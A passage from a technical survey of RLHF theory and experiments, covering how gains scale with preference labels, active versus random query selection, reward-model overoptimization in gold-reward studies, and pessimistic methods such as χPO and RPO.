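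The fitted form implies that the win rate tends to 100% as n grows. Under Bradley–Terry, the model's reward advantage over the starting model would then grow without limit, roughly like b · log n, but even an optimal policy has only a finite advantage. For example, if the starting model already gives the right one-word answer to the drinking-water question, no model can do much better than a tie. If that holds for a tenth of prompts, the win rate can't exceed 95%.

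The gain at a million labels depends heavily on what replaces this assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that offline RLHF scores 60% at 20,000 labels and 65% at 200,000, and that exploration scores 65% and 73.8%. The fitted form then reproduces the published gains of 10 and 1,000. Other continuations of the same four scores give very different gains:

| After 200,000 labels | Exploration at 1 million labels | Labels offline RLHF needs to match it | Gain |
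|---|---|---|---|
| Both tend to 100%, as in the fitted form | 78.6% | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Both tend to 85% | 77.6% | 5.4 billion | 5,400 |
| Exploration stops improving; offline RLHF follows the form | 73.8% | 30 million | 30 |
| Exploration follows the form; offline RLHF never passes 75% | 78.6% | No number suffices | Unlimited |

So the projection could be far too high or far too low. Small measurement errors also change it a lot, because the offline curve is so flat. If offline RLHF scored 66% at 200,000 labels in this example, the projected gain would be about 150, and if it scored 64%, about 18,000. A fit to a whole curve is less sensitive to these errors than this two-point calculation. But Asghari and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, and with 1,000 evaluation prompts, an error of about one percentage point is quite possible.

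Offline RLHF also requires a much longer extrapolation than exploration does. It has to reach 5,000 times the 200,000 labels that the training prompts could supply, compared with five times for exploration.

Testing a much shorter extrapolation would already be informative. The fitted form predicts a gain of about 29 at 50,000 labels, so offline RLHF should need about 1.5 million labels to catch up. If the curves were parallel, it would need 500,000. Since the simulator's labels are cheap, a laboratory could run this test. An outside group would have to reconstruct the method first, because Asghari and colleagues say they don't aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

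### The same selection rule in an earlier experiment

An earlier result gives reason to doubt that the curves will keep diverging. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had already tested the rule of picking the pair with the most varied predictions, under the name infomax. It performed very well early on but later did far worse than double Thompson sampling.

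Double Thompson sampling draws one reward estimate at random from the ensemble and picks the response that scores highest under it. It then repeats this with other estimates until it has a second, different response. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best. Infomax will use labels just to find out exactly how bad a bad response is, and Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest this is why it performed worse.

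This weakness may be less serious in the 2026 setup. In 2024 the language model, Gemini Nano, was fixed, and the learner trained only a reward model. It chose its queries from 100 responses to each prompt and was scored on the response its reward model ranked first among 100. In 2026 the 16 candidates come from a policy that improves during training, so fewer of them are clearly bad and information about them is more likely to be useful. But none of the four algorithms compared in 2026 uses double Thompson sampling, so we don't know whether infomax would still do worse than it.

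The 2024 experiment found a tenfold saving as well. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match passive exploration with 30,000, averaged over five seeds. Dwaracherla and colleagues argue, with some caution, that the advantage grows with the number of labels. (They infer this from curves that they call concave. With the axes they describe, a growing advantage would need curves that bend upwards, so either the word or the axes are probably the wrong way round.)

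But every learner's win rate also appears to level off, which the paper attributes to the limited capacity of the reward model. This leveling off alone can make the gain grow. The training setup may add to the gain, because the reward model trained only on the latest 3,200 labels at any time. The passive learner had dropped nearly nine tenths of its data after 30,000 labels, while double Thompson sampling still had all of its data after 3,000. The tenfold gain at this point is therefore weak evidence of a better rate.

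### What active selection can gain in theory

Asghari and colleagues choose responses but take prompts in random order. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose both and prove bounds for the result. Their algorithm, APO, assumes that rewards are linear in d known features. In each round it requests a label for the prompt and pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain given the labels so far.

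Das and colleagues first show in their 2024 preprint that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, each of N prompts has two responses, and the same response is always better. The two responses differ in the same way on every prompt but one. On that prompt, they differ in a direction that can't be learned from the other prompts. A learner that never sees this prompt extrapolates from the others and picks the wrong response. They prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N after T labels, and that the mistake loses log(N − 1) units of reward. With 200,000 prompts and 20,000 labels, as in the Gemma experiment, the probability is at least 80% and the loss is 12.2 units.

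The failure affects only one prompt in 200,000. Das and colleagues measure the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all prompts, that loss is 0.00006, which is too small to show up in an average win rate. The failure also requires a label budget well below the number of prompts, so a learner that samples prompts at random can eventually catch up.

For larger budgets, they prove that APO's worst-prompt loss is at most of order d · √(κ/T), up to logarithmic factors. Here κ measures how flat the logistic curve gets. It is 4 when all rewards are equal and about 150 when they differ by up to 5. They also prove that no selection method can guarantee better than order d/√T. So in the worst case active selection can't beat a 1/√T rate, and it saves at most a constant factor over any baseline that reaches this rate. The diverging curves that Asghari and colleagues project are still possible, because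 the lower bound uses problems whose reward differences shrink as T grows, and a learner can improve faster on one fixed problem.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* lets the learner skip questions, so the savings in labels grow with the length of training. The learner needs at most about d²/Δ² labels, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the smallest difference in reward between the best response and a worse one on any prompt. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels whether training lasts a hundred thousand rounds or a billion. But language models produce many responses of nearly equal quality, which makes Δ small, and at Δ = 0.01 the figure rises to a million.

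Das and colleagues report clear improvements over choosing prompts at random in experiments with GPT-2 on film reviews and Gemma-2b on assistant responses. They used a batch version of APO, which is faster than the version they analysed. *ActiveDPO* (2025), presented at ICLR 2026, drops the separate reward model. The current language model generates pairs, a criterion selects a batch to label, and DPO trains on the new labels. The method was motivated by the view that earlier methods either lack strong theory or rely on assumptions such as linear rewards.

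### Random selection is hard to beat

Oh and colleagues tested active selection against random selection in online DPO, with four models of up to 7 billion parameters, several labellers and three seeds per setting. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. With labellers from the GPT-5 family it won all six:

| Task | Trained model | Labeller | Random selection | Active selection |
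|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 65.1 ± 3.1 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 1.5 |

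These are win rates in percent against the model before online DPO. In two rows, active selection left the model slightly worse than it started. Active selection also took 20 times as long per cycle (181 seconds instead of 9).

Oh and colleagues' explanation is that a modern model's own responses are already varied and relevant, so a random pair is nearly as informative as a carefully chosen one. That would explain a tie, but hardly a 19-point deficit.

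The selection rule is a more likely explanation. It first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which are the pairs whose labels the model predicts with the most confidence. If the implicit rewards are right, a difference of 3 means that the label can be predicted correctly 95% of the time. The members of an ensemble would tend to agree on such a pair, so Asghari and colleagues' rule would skip it. The two results therefore don't contradict each other. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one rule, and their conclusion applies more to methods that select confident pairs than to active selection in general.

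Their budget was also small and fixed. Each run had 625 steps of 64 pairs with four updates per sample, or about 10,000 labels, so the experiment can't show whether the curves would have diverged or met later.

Active selection did seem to help prevent collapse in one setting. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with Beaver's labels, random selection lowered its accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, while active selection left it unchanged. But this protection isn't reliable. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained to follow instructions using a weak reward model, active selection lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, while random selection raised it by 1.1.

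### More prompts are not more labels

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides the most pessimistic evidence on scaling. They trained GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, with PPO on more than 200,000 prompts. Its reward rose steadily, but its scores in mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. Asghari and colleagues cite the paper as a sign that current methods gain little from more preference data.

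The experiment doesn't quite support that reading. Hou and colleagues trained the reward model once and then added prompts for the policy, so the number of preference labels, which is the quantity used in the theorems, stayed constant. A plateau would be expected once the policy had learned all it could from a fixed reward model. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) even reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

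Hou and colleagues found that reward models improved with more labels. They trained the models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and tested how well each model picked the best of several answers. Adding questions and adding solutions per question both helped, but for the same total number of labels, having more questions helped more. With 40 solutions per question, performance improved almost linearly with the number of questions. These labels mark answers as right or wrong instead of comparing two responses, but the results at least show a reward model that keeps improving with more data.

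Much of that improvement didn't carry over to the trained policy. Using the reward model to choose the best of several answers raised scores far more than using it to train the policy. With four responses per prompt, PPO raised the average score over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3, and with sixteen, to 53.0. With a larger reward model, the averages were 53.5 and 53.6. A trained policy's scores can therefore level off as labels are added even while the reward model is still improving, and choosing better queries won't fix that.

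The gain from RLHF also depends on the size of the policy. With a fixed reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Asghari and colleagues tested only a 9-billion-parameter policy, with a much larger model as labeller. If the labeller is no stronger than the policy it trains, the policy may have less to learn from the labels, and both curves could level off much earlier than the fitted form implies.

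## Measured reward gaps and overoptimization

A gold-reward experiment avoids the unreliable conversion from win rate to reward by treating the scores of an existing reward model, usually a large one, as the true rewards. This gold reward model labels pairs of responses, the learner trains on the labels without seeing the scores, and the gold model then scores the learner's policy.

These experiments measure the gap in gold-model reward between two available policies, usually the trained policy and the one it started from. The gap to the optimal policy usually stays unknown, because the gold model can't score every possible output. Training directly against the gold model gives only a lower bound on the optimal policy's reward. The measured gaps can still test some theorems, because the best offline guarantees hold for any comparison policy, including the starting one.

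### Gold reward rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this design to study how far a policy can safely optimize a learned reward. The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The learned reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each learned model with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score.

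Gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b (α and β in Gao and colleagues' notation) are fitted and differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, and its gain falls to zero at a divergence of 25.

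Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and it still fit when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't hold close to the starting policy.

Any imperfect reward model will somewhat overstate the gold reward of the responses it selects. If the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for favourable noise. When the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra unit of learned reward brings only half a unit of gold reward, but gold reward never falls. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore have another cause, such as errors that grow as responses become less like the labelled ones.

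More labels gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimization, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference, but one pass over four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so the reward models were limited by the amount of data rather than the amount of training.

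Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made the policy stop moving earlier, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, which is awkward for the standard practice of using one. They caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal divergences don't mean equal amounts of optimization.

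DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. Performance rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model started to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly declined.

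Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's win rate in place of gold reward. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a curve quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and the best-of-n formula has that shape. The win rates rise and then fall, but the data don't establish which formula describes this pattern.

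### How much n labels can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing law for the number of labels in September 2026. They reduce RLHF to picking an item from a list. There is a large set of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Annotators compare n pairs, which the experimenter chooses without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The policy sees the labels and picks a relevant response, but its KL divergence from a starting policy that knows nothing about rewards may not exceed K. Its expected gain in gold reward over the starting policy is then at most

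σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pn) } )

The limit of σ√(2K) holds because the starting policy's reward is normally distributed, and raising the mean of a normal variable by g standard deviations takes a divergence of at least g²/2. The other term comes from the number of labels. The n labeled pairs contain at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn are relevant to a given prompt. The labels provide no information about the rest, so the policy can't do better than the best of about 2pn normal draws. The expected maximum of m such draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

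Noisy Bradley–Terry labels leave this upper bound unchanged. If annotators compare every pair among √(2n) responses, a policy can come within a factor of about √2 of the bound once K and the number of labels are both large. In practice, the budget K should grow like log(pn), because a smaller budget wastes labels and a larger one adds nothing.

Collecting more labels increases the possible gain only slightly. If p is 0.1%, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and 3 million allow at most 4.2.

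The bound agrees with the first part of Gao's curves, where gold reward grows roughly in proportion to √K. It also confirms that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning must fail near the starting policy, because no policy can gain more than √2 · σ per unit of d. It does not predict the later fall in gold reward. If a learner scored each response by its expected gold reward given the labels, gold reward would level off without falling, because the learned reward would be right on average. Real reward models make systematic errors, which the theory does not cover.

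The result looks very different from the guarantees for online learners, whose gaps shrink at a rate of 1/√n or faster. Those proofs assume that rewards come from a limited class of functions, so labels on some responses give information about the rewards of others. Here a label on one response gives no information about the others, and extra labels only lengthen the list of candidates.

For the experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. It labelled up to 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of these labels. Each reward model then chose among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, either by best-of-n or by the reweighting formula for the optimal KL-regularized policy, with the amount of optimization set to whatever gave the highest gold reward. The table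 shows R² for four functions of n fitted to ten reward models per row:

| Reward model | Labels | Selection | √log n | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noise-free | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noise-free | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

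This is convincing evidence that peak gold reward grows about as slowly as a logarithm in this setting, but much weaker evidence for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 labels, √log n and log n are almost linear functions of each other, so if one were exactly right, the other would still fit with an R² of about 0.998. With noise-free labels, paired tests favour √log n for the two larger reward models but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, log n fits slightly better for the smallest model.

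The experiment also doesn't show that the theory's mechanism produced the improvement. Taken literally, the theory implies no gain on the new prompts, since annotators had almost certainly never compared those responses. The reward models succeeded by generalizing from other prompts, which the theory represents only through p, and nobody measured p. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of 8, so p would have to be below about 0.5% for the label term to remain the limiting factor up to 300,000 labels. The number of prompts also grew with the number of labels, so part of the improvement may come from more varied prompts.

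Two other differences matter less. Gold scores were skewed instead of normal on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues inspected, and they trained no policy. Training no policy had an advantage, though. They had a gold score for every response in each pool of 8,192, so they could have calculated the best policy for that pool and the exact gap to it, as in a small bandit problem. They reported gains over the starting policy instead.

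### Pessimism and single-policy coverage

Offline theory explains the fall in gold reward by coverage. Let ε be the typical error of the learned reward differences on pairs from the reference policy. A policy π that favours other responses may run into larger errors, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much larger. The average error on π's own responses is at most about √C(π) · ε, where

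C(π) = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over π's own responses

The earlier coverage measure was the largest value of a ratio, and this is an average of the same ratio. In the two-response example, the average is 1 for the reference policy, 2.4 for the optimal policy at β = 0.5, and 10 for the policy that always gives the better response.

A learner that simply maximizes the learned reward is drawn to policies whose errors happen to be large and flattering. A guarantee for it has to allow for the worst-covered policy in the class, which is called all-policy coverage. A pessimistic learner first marks down each policy by as much as its reward might be overestimated, so a poorly covered policy can win only if it looks good even after the markdown. Now only the coverage of the policy it competes with matters. With n labels, the reward gap between any comparison policy π and the learned one is then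 of order

√( C(π) · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

times a factor that depends on the reward range. This is a single-policy guarantee. It promises little about a policy that the data barely cover, but it rules out being misled by one.

The markdown for uncertainty can take several forms. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives one from the KL penalty, replacing the uncertain reward r with −β log E[e^(−r/β)]. If the uncertainty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ − σ²/(2β). At β = 0.5, a response with an estimated reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 1, so it ranks below a response with an estimate of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which scores 1.46. Best-of-n sampling can also select responses pessimistically, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that this helps in a deliberately simplified model of language and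 rewards.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

The KL penalty is also a markdown for leaving the data, but it is far too small for rare responses. Always giving a response that the reference policy produces once in a million times adds only 13.8 to the KL divergence, while C(π) rises to a million. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore add a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which equals C(π) up to a constant and a factor of two. In the DPO loss this takes one change. Where DPO has log z, with z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), their method χPO has

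z + log z

They also clip extreme values. With rewards between 0 and R_max, the optimal policy under the new penalty can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R_max/β, compared with e^(R_max/β) under the KL penalty alone. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 21 and 485 million.

The proof divides χPO's reward gap to a comparison policy π into three parts:

√C(π) · ε + β · C(π) + ε²/β

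The middle term is the price of caution, since the penalty also marks down good policies. The last one is what remains of overoptimization. Choosing β to balance them gives a gap of order

V_max · exp(2R_max) · √( C(π) · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

The right β depends on the coverage of the comparison policy, which the learner doesn't know. Without that knowledge, C(π) replaces √C(π).

Since the reference policy has C = 1, the theorem also bounds how far χPO can fall below its starting point, which is the gap a gold-reward curve shows. For R_max = 1, V_max = 2, log(|Π|/δ) = 100 and 100,000 labels, this bound is 0.47, ignoring constant factors. The corresponding bound relative to a policy with C = 10 is 1.5, which is more than the whole reward range.

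Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference from DPO with four responses. The reference policy gives a familiar response, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled pairs. One of them is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner knows this but not which is which. The fourth response is worth 0 and takes up the remaining probability. In about 14% of datasets neither rare response appears, and the learner may then bet on the wrong one. For n = 10,000, such a learner falls short of always giving the familiar response by these amounts:

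| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| 0.05 | 0.344 | 0.0004 |
| 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.0006 |

DPO puts most of its probability on the worthless response at the two smaller values of β, whereas χPO gives that response about 0.1%. At β = 0.11, DPO does fine, and better than χPO. This example therefore shows that DPO is sensitive to the choice of β. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to make it fail at every β.

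Their experiment compares the two methods on Reddit summaries with a model of 1 billion parameters. It measures GPT-4o's win rate against a baseline and not a reward gap. The table gives means and standard errors over three seeds:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
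| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO showed the predicted robustness, and the effect is very large. At β = 0.005, DPO collapses while χPO does not. But the two are tied at DPO's usual setting (the first row), so χPO has shown no advantage over a well-tuned DPO. Comparing them at equal β also favours χPO, because its penalty adds a second term to DPO's. Running DPO at larger values of β would show whether a stronger penalty of the same kind can make it as robust as χPO.

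The theorem assumes an exact minimizer, so it doesn't predict how the results in the table change with the number of passes. Even χPO loses 8 points between the second and the fourth pass at β = 0.05. Testing the coverage explanation would require changing coverage. With a gold reward model, one could make good responses rarer in the data and check whether doubling C(π) doubles the number of labels χPO needs for the same gap.

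These results all depend on the Bradley–Terry model. Under the general preference model, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can have a guarantee that requires coverage of only a single policy. They construct two preference models that no algorithm can distinguish, however much data it has, even though the data cover an equilibrium policy of each with a ratio of at most 2. Any algorithm therefore has an expected duality gap of at least 1/16 on one of them (1/8 in the paper, which uses a payoff scale twice as wide). The gap arises because an opponent may have a strong reply that never appears in the data, even when the data cover the equilibrium. A variant of χPO that trains by self-play still works if the data cover a nearly best reply to every policy.

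### Adding a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reach pessimism by way of an adversary. Their theoretical algorithm looks for the policy that does best when an adversary chooses the reward function. The adversary wants the policy's reward to be low relative to that of a baseline policy, but it pays for reward functions that fit the labels badly. Under certain conditions, the solution is the same as minimizing

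DPO loss + η · β · (average of −log π on baseline responses)

where η sets the strength of the second term. This is an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, and in their experiments the baseline responses are the preferred ones in the dataset. They call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). Apart from the choice of responses, it is XPO with the sign of the bonus reversed. XPO lowers the probability of familiar responses in order to explore, and RPO raises it in order to stay safe.

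In a small example, responses a, b and c have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only labeled comparison is that a beats b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the rest is split between a and c. DPO may therefore produce c, the worst response, half of the time. The supervised term removes the ambiguity by pushing the probability of a to 100%.

For reward functions between 0 and R, the theorem bounds the reward gap to any comparison policy by a quantity of order

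(1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √( log N / n )

plus a KL term that also shrinks like 1/√n. N counts the distinguishable reward functions, and C measures how much larger reward errors can be on the comparison policy's responses than on the data. This is again a single-policy guarantee.

The equivalence between the adversarial algorithm and the simple loss requires a convexity-like condition on the class of reward functions. Liu and colleagues point out that linear models and some broader classes satisfy it. Huang and colleagues call the condition unrealistic for language models and prove that without it, DPO with a supervised term has no single-policy guarantee.

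In the four-response example, the class contains two reward functions, which differ only in which rare response is worth 1. The supervised term does not distinguish between them, so RPO can choose the wrong one, as DPO does. If the class also contained their average, in which each rare response is worth 0.5, RPO would choose that. At n = 10,000 and β = 0.02, it would then give the familiar response 99.98% of the time. Both theorems are correct, but neither establishes whether a neural network behaves more like the larger class or the smaller one. Oddly, the guarantee for XPO, the optimistic version, needs no such condition and holds for general policy classes.

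Liu and colleagues tested RPO by following the training recipes of two public chat models from the Zephyr series. They report that it beats DPO on prompts like those in the training data and on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. These results support RPO as a method, but they don't measure the reward gap in the theorem. Their more specific evidence is that the preferred responses lose much less probability under RPO than under DPO, which they interpret as reduced overoptimization. But a smaller loss is not an improvement in itself. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved while the preferred responses were losing probability, and they conclude that some loss is necessary for improvement.

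RPO and χPO both require some knowledge of the data's source, either the reference policy or a well-covered baseline. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes PEPO, which has a single-policy guarantee without requiring this knowledge. The proof covers problems with finitely many prompts and responses.

### Does coverage explain the advantage of online training?

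Pessimism lets an offline learner match the best policy that its data cover, but not find a better one whose responses nobody has labelled. An online learner can find such a policy because it collects labels on its own responses. Coverage theory therefore explains why online training could outperform offline training, and it implies that the advantage should shrink as the offline data improve.

Google DeepMind researchers compared online and offline alignment methods in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Online methods had a clear advantage in their overoptimization experiments. After a series of ablations, they concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the difference by itself. Offline training produced policies that were good at picking the better of two responses but worse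 at writing responses, and online training did the opposite. The researchers regard sampling from the current policy as pivotal.

Song and colleagues focus on coverage. Their theorems, described earlier, show that DPO needs much broader coverage than PPO-style training, which can apply the KL penalty to responses outside the data. Under DPO, probability can shift to such responses without being penalised, as with response c in the example above.

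A theorem of this kind shows that poor coverage can ruin offline training, but not that it did so in a particular experiment. The DeepMind ablations test whether it did, so they can't refute the theorem. They may not refute the coverage explanation either. A better dataset covers more responses, but no dataset comes close to covering everything a language model could write. DPO's loss would still leave out the uncovered responses, so the online advantage would persist even if Song and colleagues are right about its cause.

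The trade-off between ranking pairs accurately and generating good responses also fits the coverage account. DPO trains a policy to rank the pairs in the dataset, and the factor √C(π) means that accuracy on those pairs need not carry over to the policy's own responses. An online learner has to be accurate only on responses like its own, so it can generate good responses and still rank old pairs incorrectly. But the trade-off would also appear if sampling made optimization easier, regardless of what the data cover. The DeepMind researchers' conclusion is therefore the safer reading of their experiments, and the coverage account remains a plausible explanation of why sampling matters.

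The two meanings of "online" make the evidence harder to interpret. If PPO with a fixed reward model beats DPO on the same labels, the advantage must come from sampling or optimization. A learner that also gets fresh labels has more information. A gold-reward experiment could separate these effects by training three policies at several levels of coverage: DPO on fixed pairs, DPO on new pairs labelled by a reward model fitted to the fixed pairs, and DPO on new pairs labelled by the gold model. The gap between the first two would measure the benefit of sampling, and the gap between the last two would measure the benefit of new labels. If coverage explains the gaps, both should narrow as the fixed pairs cover more of the good responses. If the first gap stays the same, sampling must help for some other reason.

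## Tests of the assumptions behind the guarantees

The guarantees depend on several conditions besides coverage. Most of the theorems assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with no other noise in the labels, that the model class contains the optimal policy, and that training actually minimizes the objective. Many proofs also require that a small error on the training data imply a small loss of reward. If one of these conditions fails, the theorem no longer applies, although the algorithm may still work. Experimenters have tested some of the conditions by deliberately violating them. For others, the main evidence is a bound on how much a violation could worsen the result.

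### Log-odds around a triangle

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their rewards, so the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C must add up to the log-odds of A beating C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both log-odds are 1, and A must beat C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. The log-odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A therefore sum to zero.

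Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how badly Bradley–Terry fails using the triangle-curl, which is the average squared sum of the log-odds around a triangle of three randomly drawn responses. They prove that it is zero exactly when some reward function fits the preferences. When it is positive, DPO's loss may exceed the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, however large the network. The part of this excess due to Bradley–Terry is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, and some of the excess is unavoidable if the win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

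In the cyclic population of three groups, with the three responses drawn equally often, the triangle-curl is 0.96, so the bound on the excess is 0.040. The exact value is 0.038, because the best reward function predicts even odds for every pair, although one side wins two thirds of the time. More labels don't reduce this excess. With 100,000 labels and scores between −1 and 1, the general sampling term in the bound is already down to 0.018, though a further term depends on the complexity of the network.

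Preferences can violate Bradley–Terry without forming a cycle, and a search for cycles would miss these violations. If A beats C 73% of the time instead of 88%, the order A, B, C is still consistent, but no reward function fits and the triangle-curl is 0.22.

A judge's single verdicts can also form a cycle when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. If the judge flips a coin for each pair among three equally good responses, this happens a quarter of the time. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo violated transitivity on 21% to 23% of instructions, which is close to the coin-flip rate and may reflect erratic judging more than cyclic preferences. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of 4% to 8% is harder to interpret without repeated verdicts on each pair.

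Measuring the triangle-curl would settle the question, but Wills and colleagues leave an estimator to future work. An estimator would need many labels per pair. With 100 labels on each of three pairs, all with preference rates near 73%, the sum around the triangle has a standard error of about 0.39, which is small enough to distinguish a sum of 1 from zero but too large to distinguish a sum of 0.5.

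Many of the language-model experiments described earlier can't test this assumption. Chen and colleagues labelled SE-POPO's data with a reward model, and Asghari and colleagues drew their labels from the Bradley–Terry formula. Labels that come from a score have no underlying cycles, so these results don't show how the algorithms would perform with people whose preferences are cyclic.

### When the model class is too small

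Even if a reward function exists, the network may be unable to represent it. The bound by Wills and colleagues has a separate term for this error, which goes to zero extremely slowly as the network grows. For a smooth reward function of d input numbers, the term shrinks like (depth × width)^(−4/d). With d = 100, depth × width must increase by a factor of about 34 million to halve it. Real networks presumably do much better because real rewards have structure beyond smoothness, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

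A restricted policy class can also cause a problem specific to DPO. Wills and colleagues report that Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2026) showed that the restriction can prevent the rewards implied by DPO policies from matching the true reward, even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

For online learning, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, calculate what a wrong class does to regret. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best reward function in the class. Their regret bound is of order

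(1/β) · [ d · log(N·T/δ) + T · ζ² ]

where N is the number of reward functions in the class and d is a measure of its complexity similar to the eluder dimension. The logarithmic part is the familiar fast rate. The other part grows in proportion to T, so the average gap stops falling at about ζ²/β.

In the two-response example, a reward function that is 0.05 too high on the better response and 0.05 too low on the worse one causes a regret of 0.0025 per round at β = 0.5, as calculated earlier. The bound is 0.005 at β = 0.5 and 0.05 at β = 0.05.

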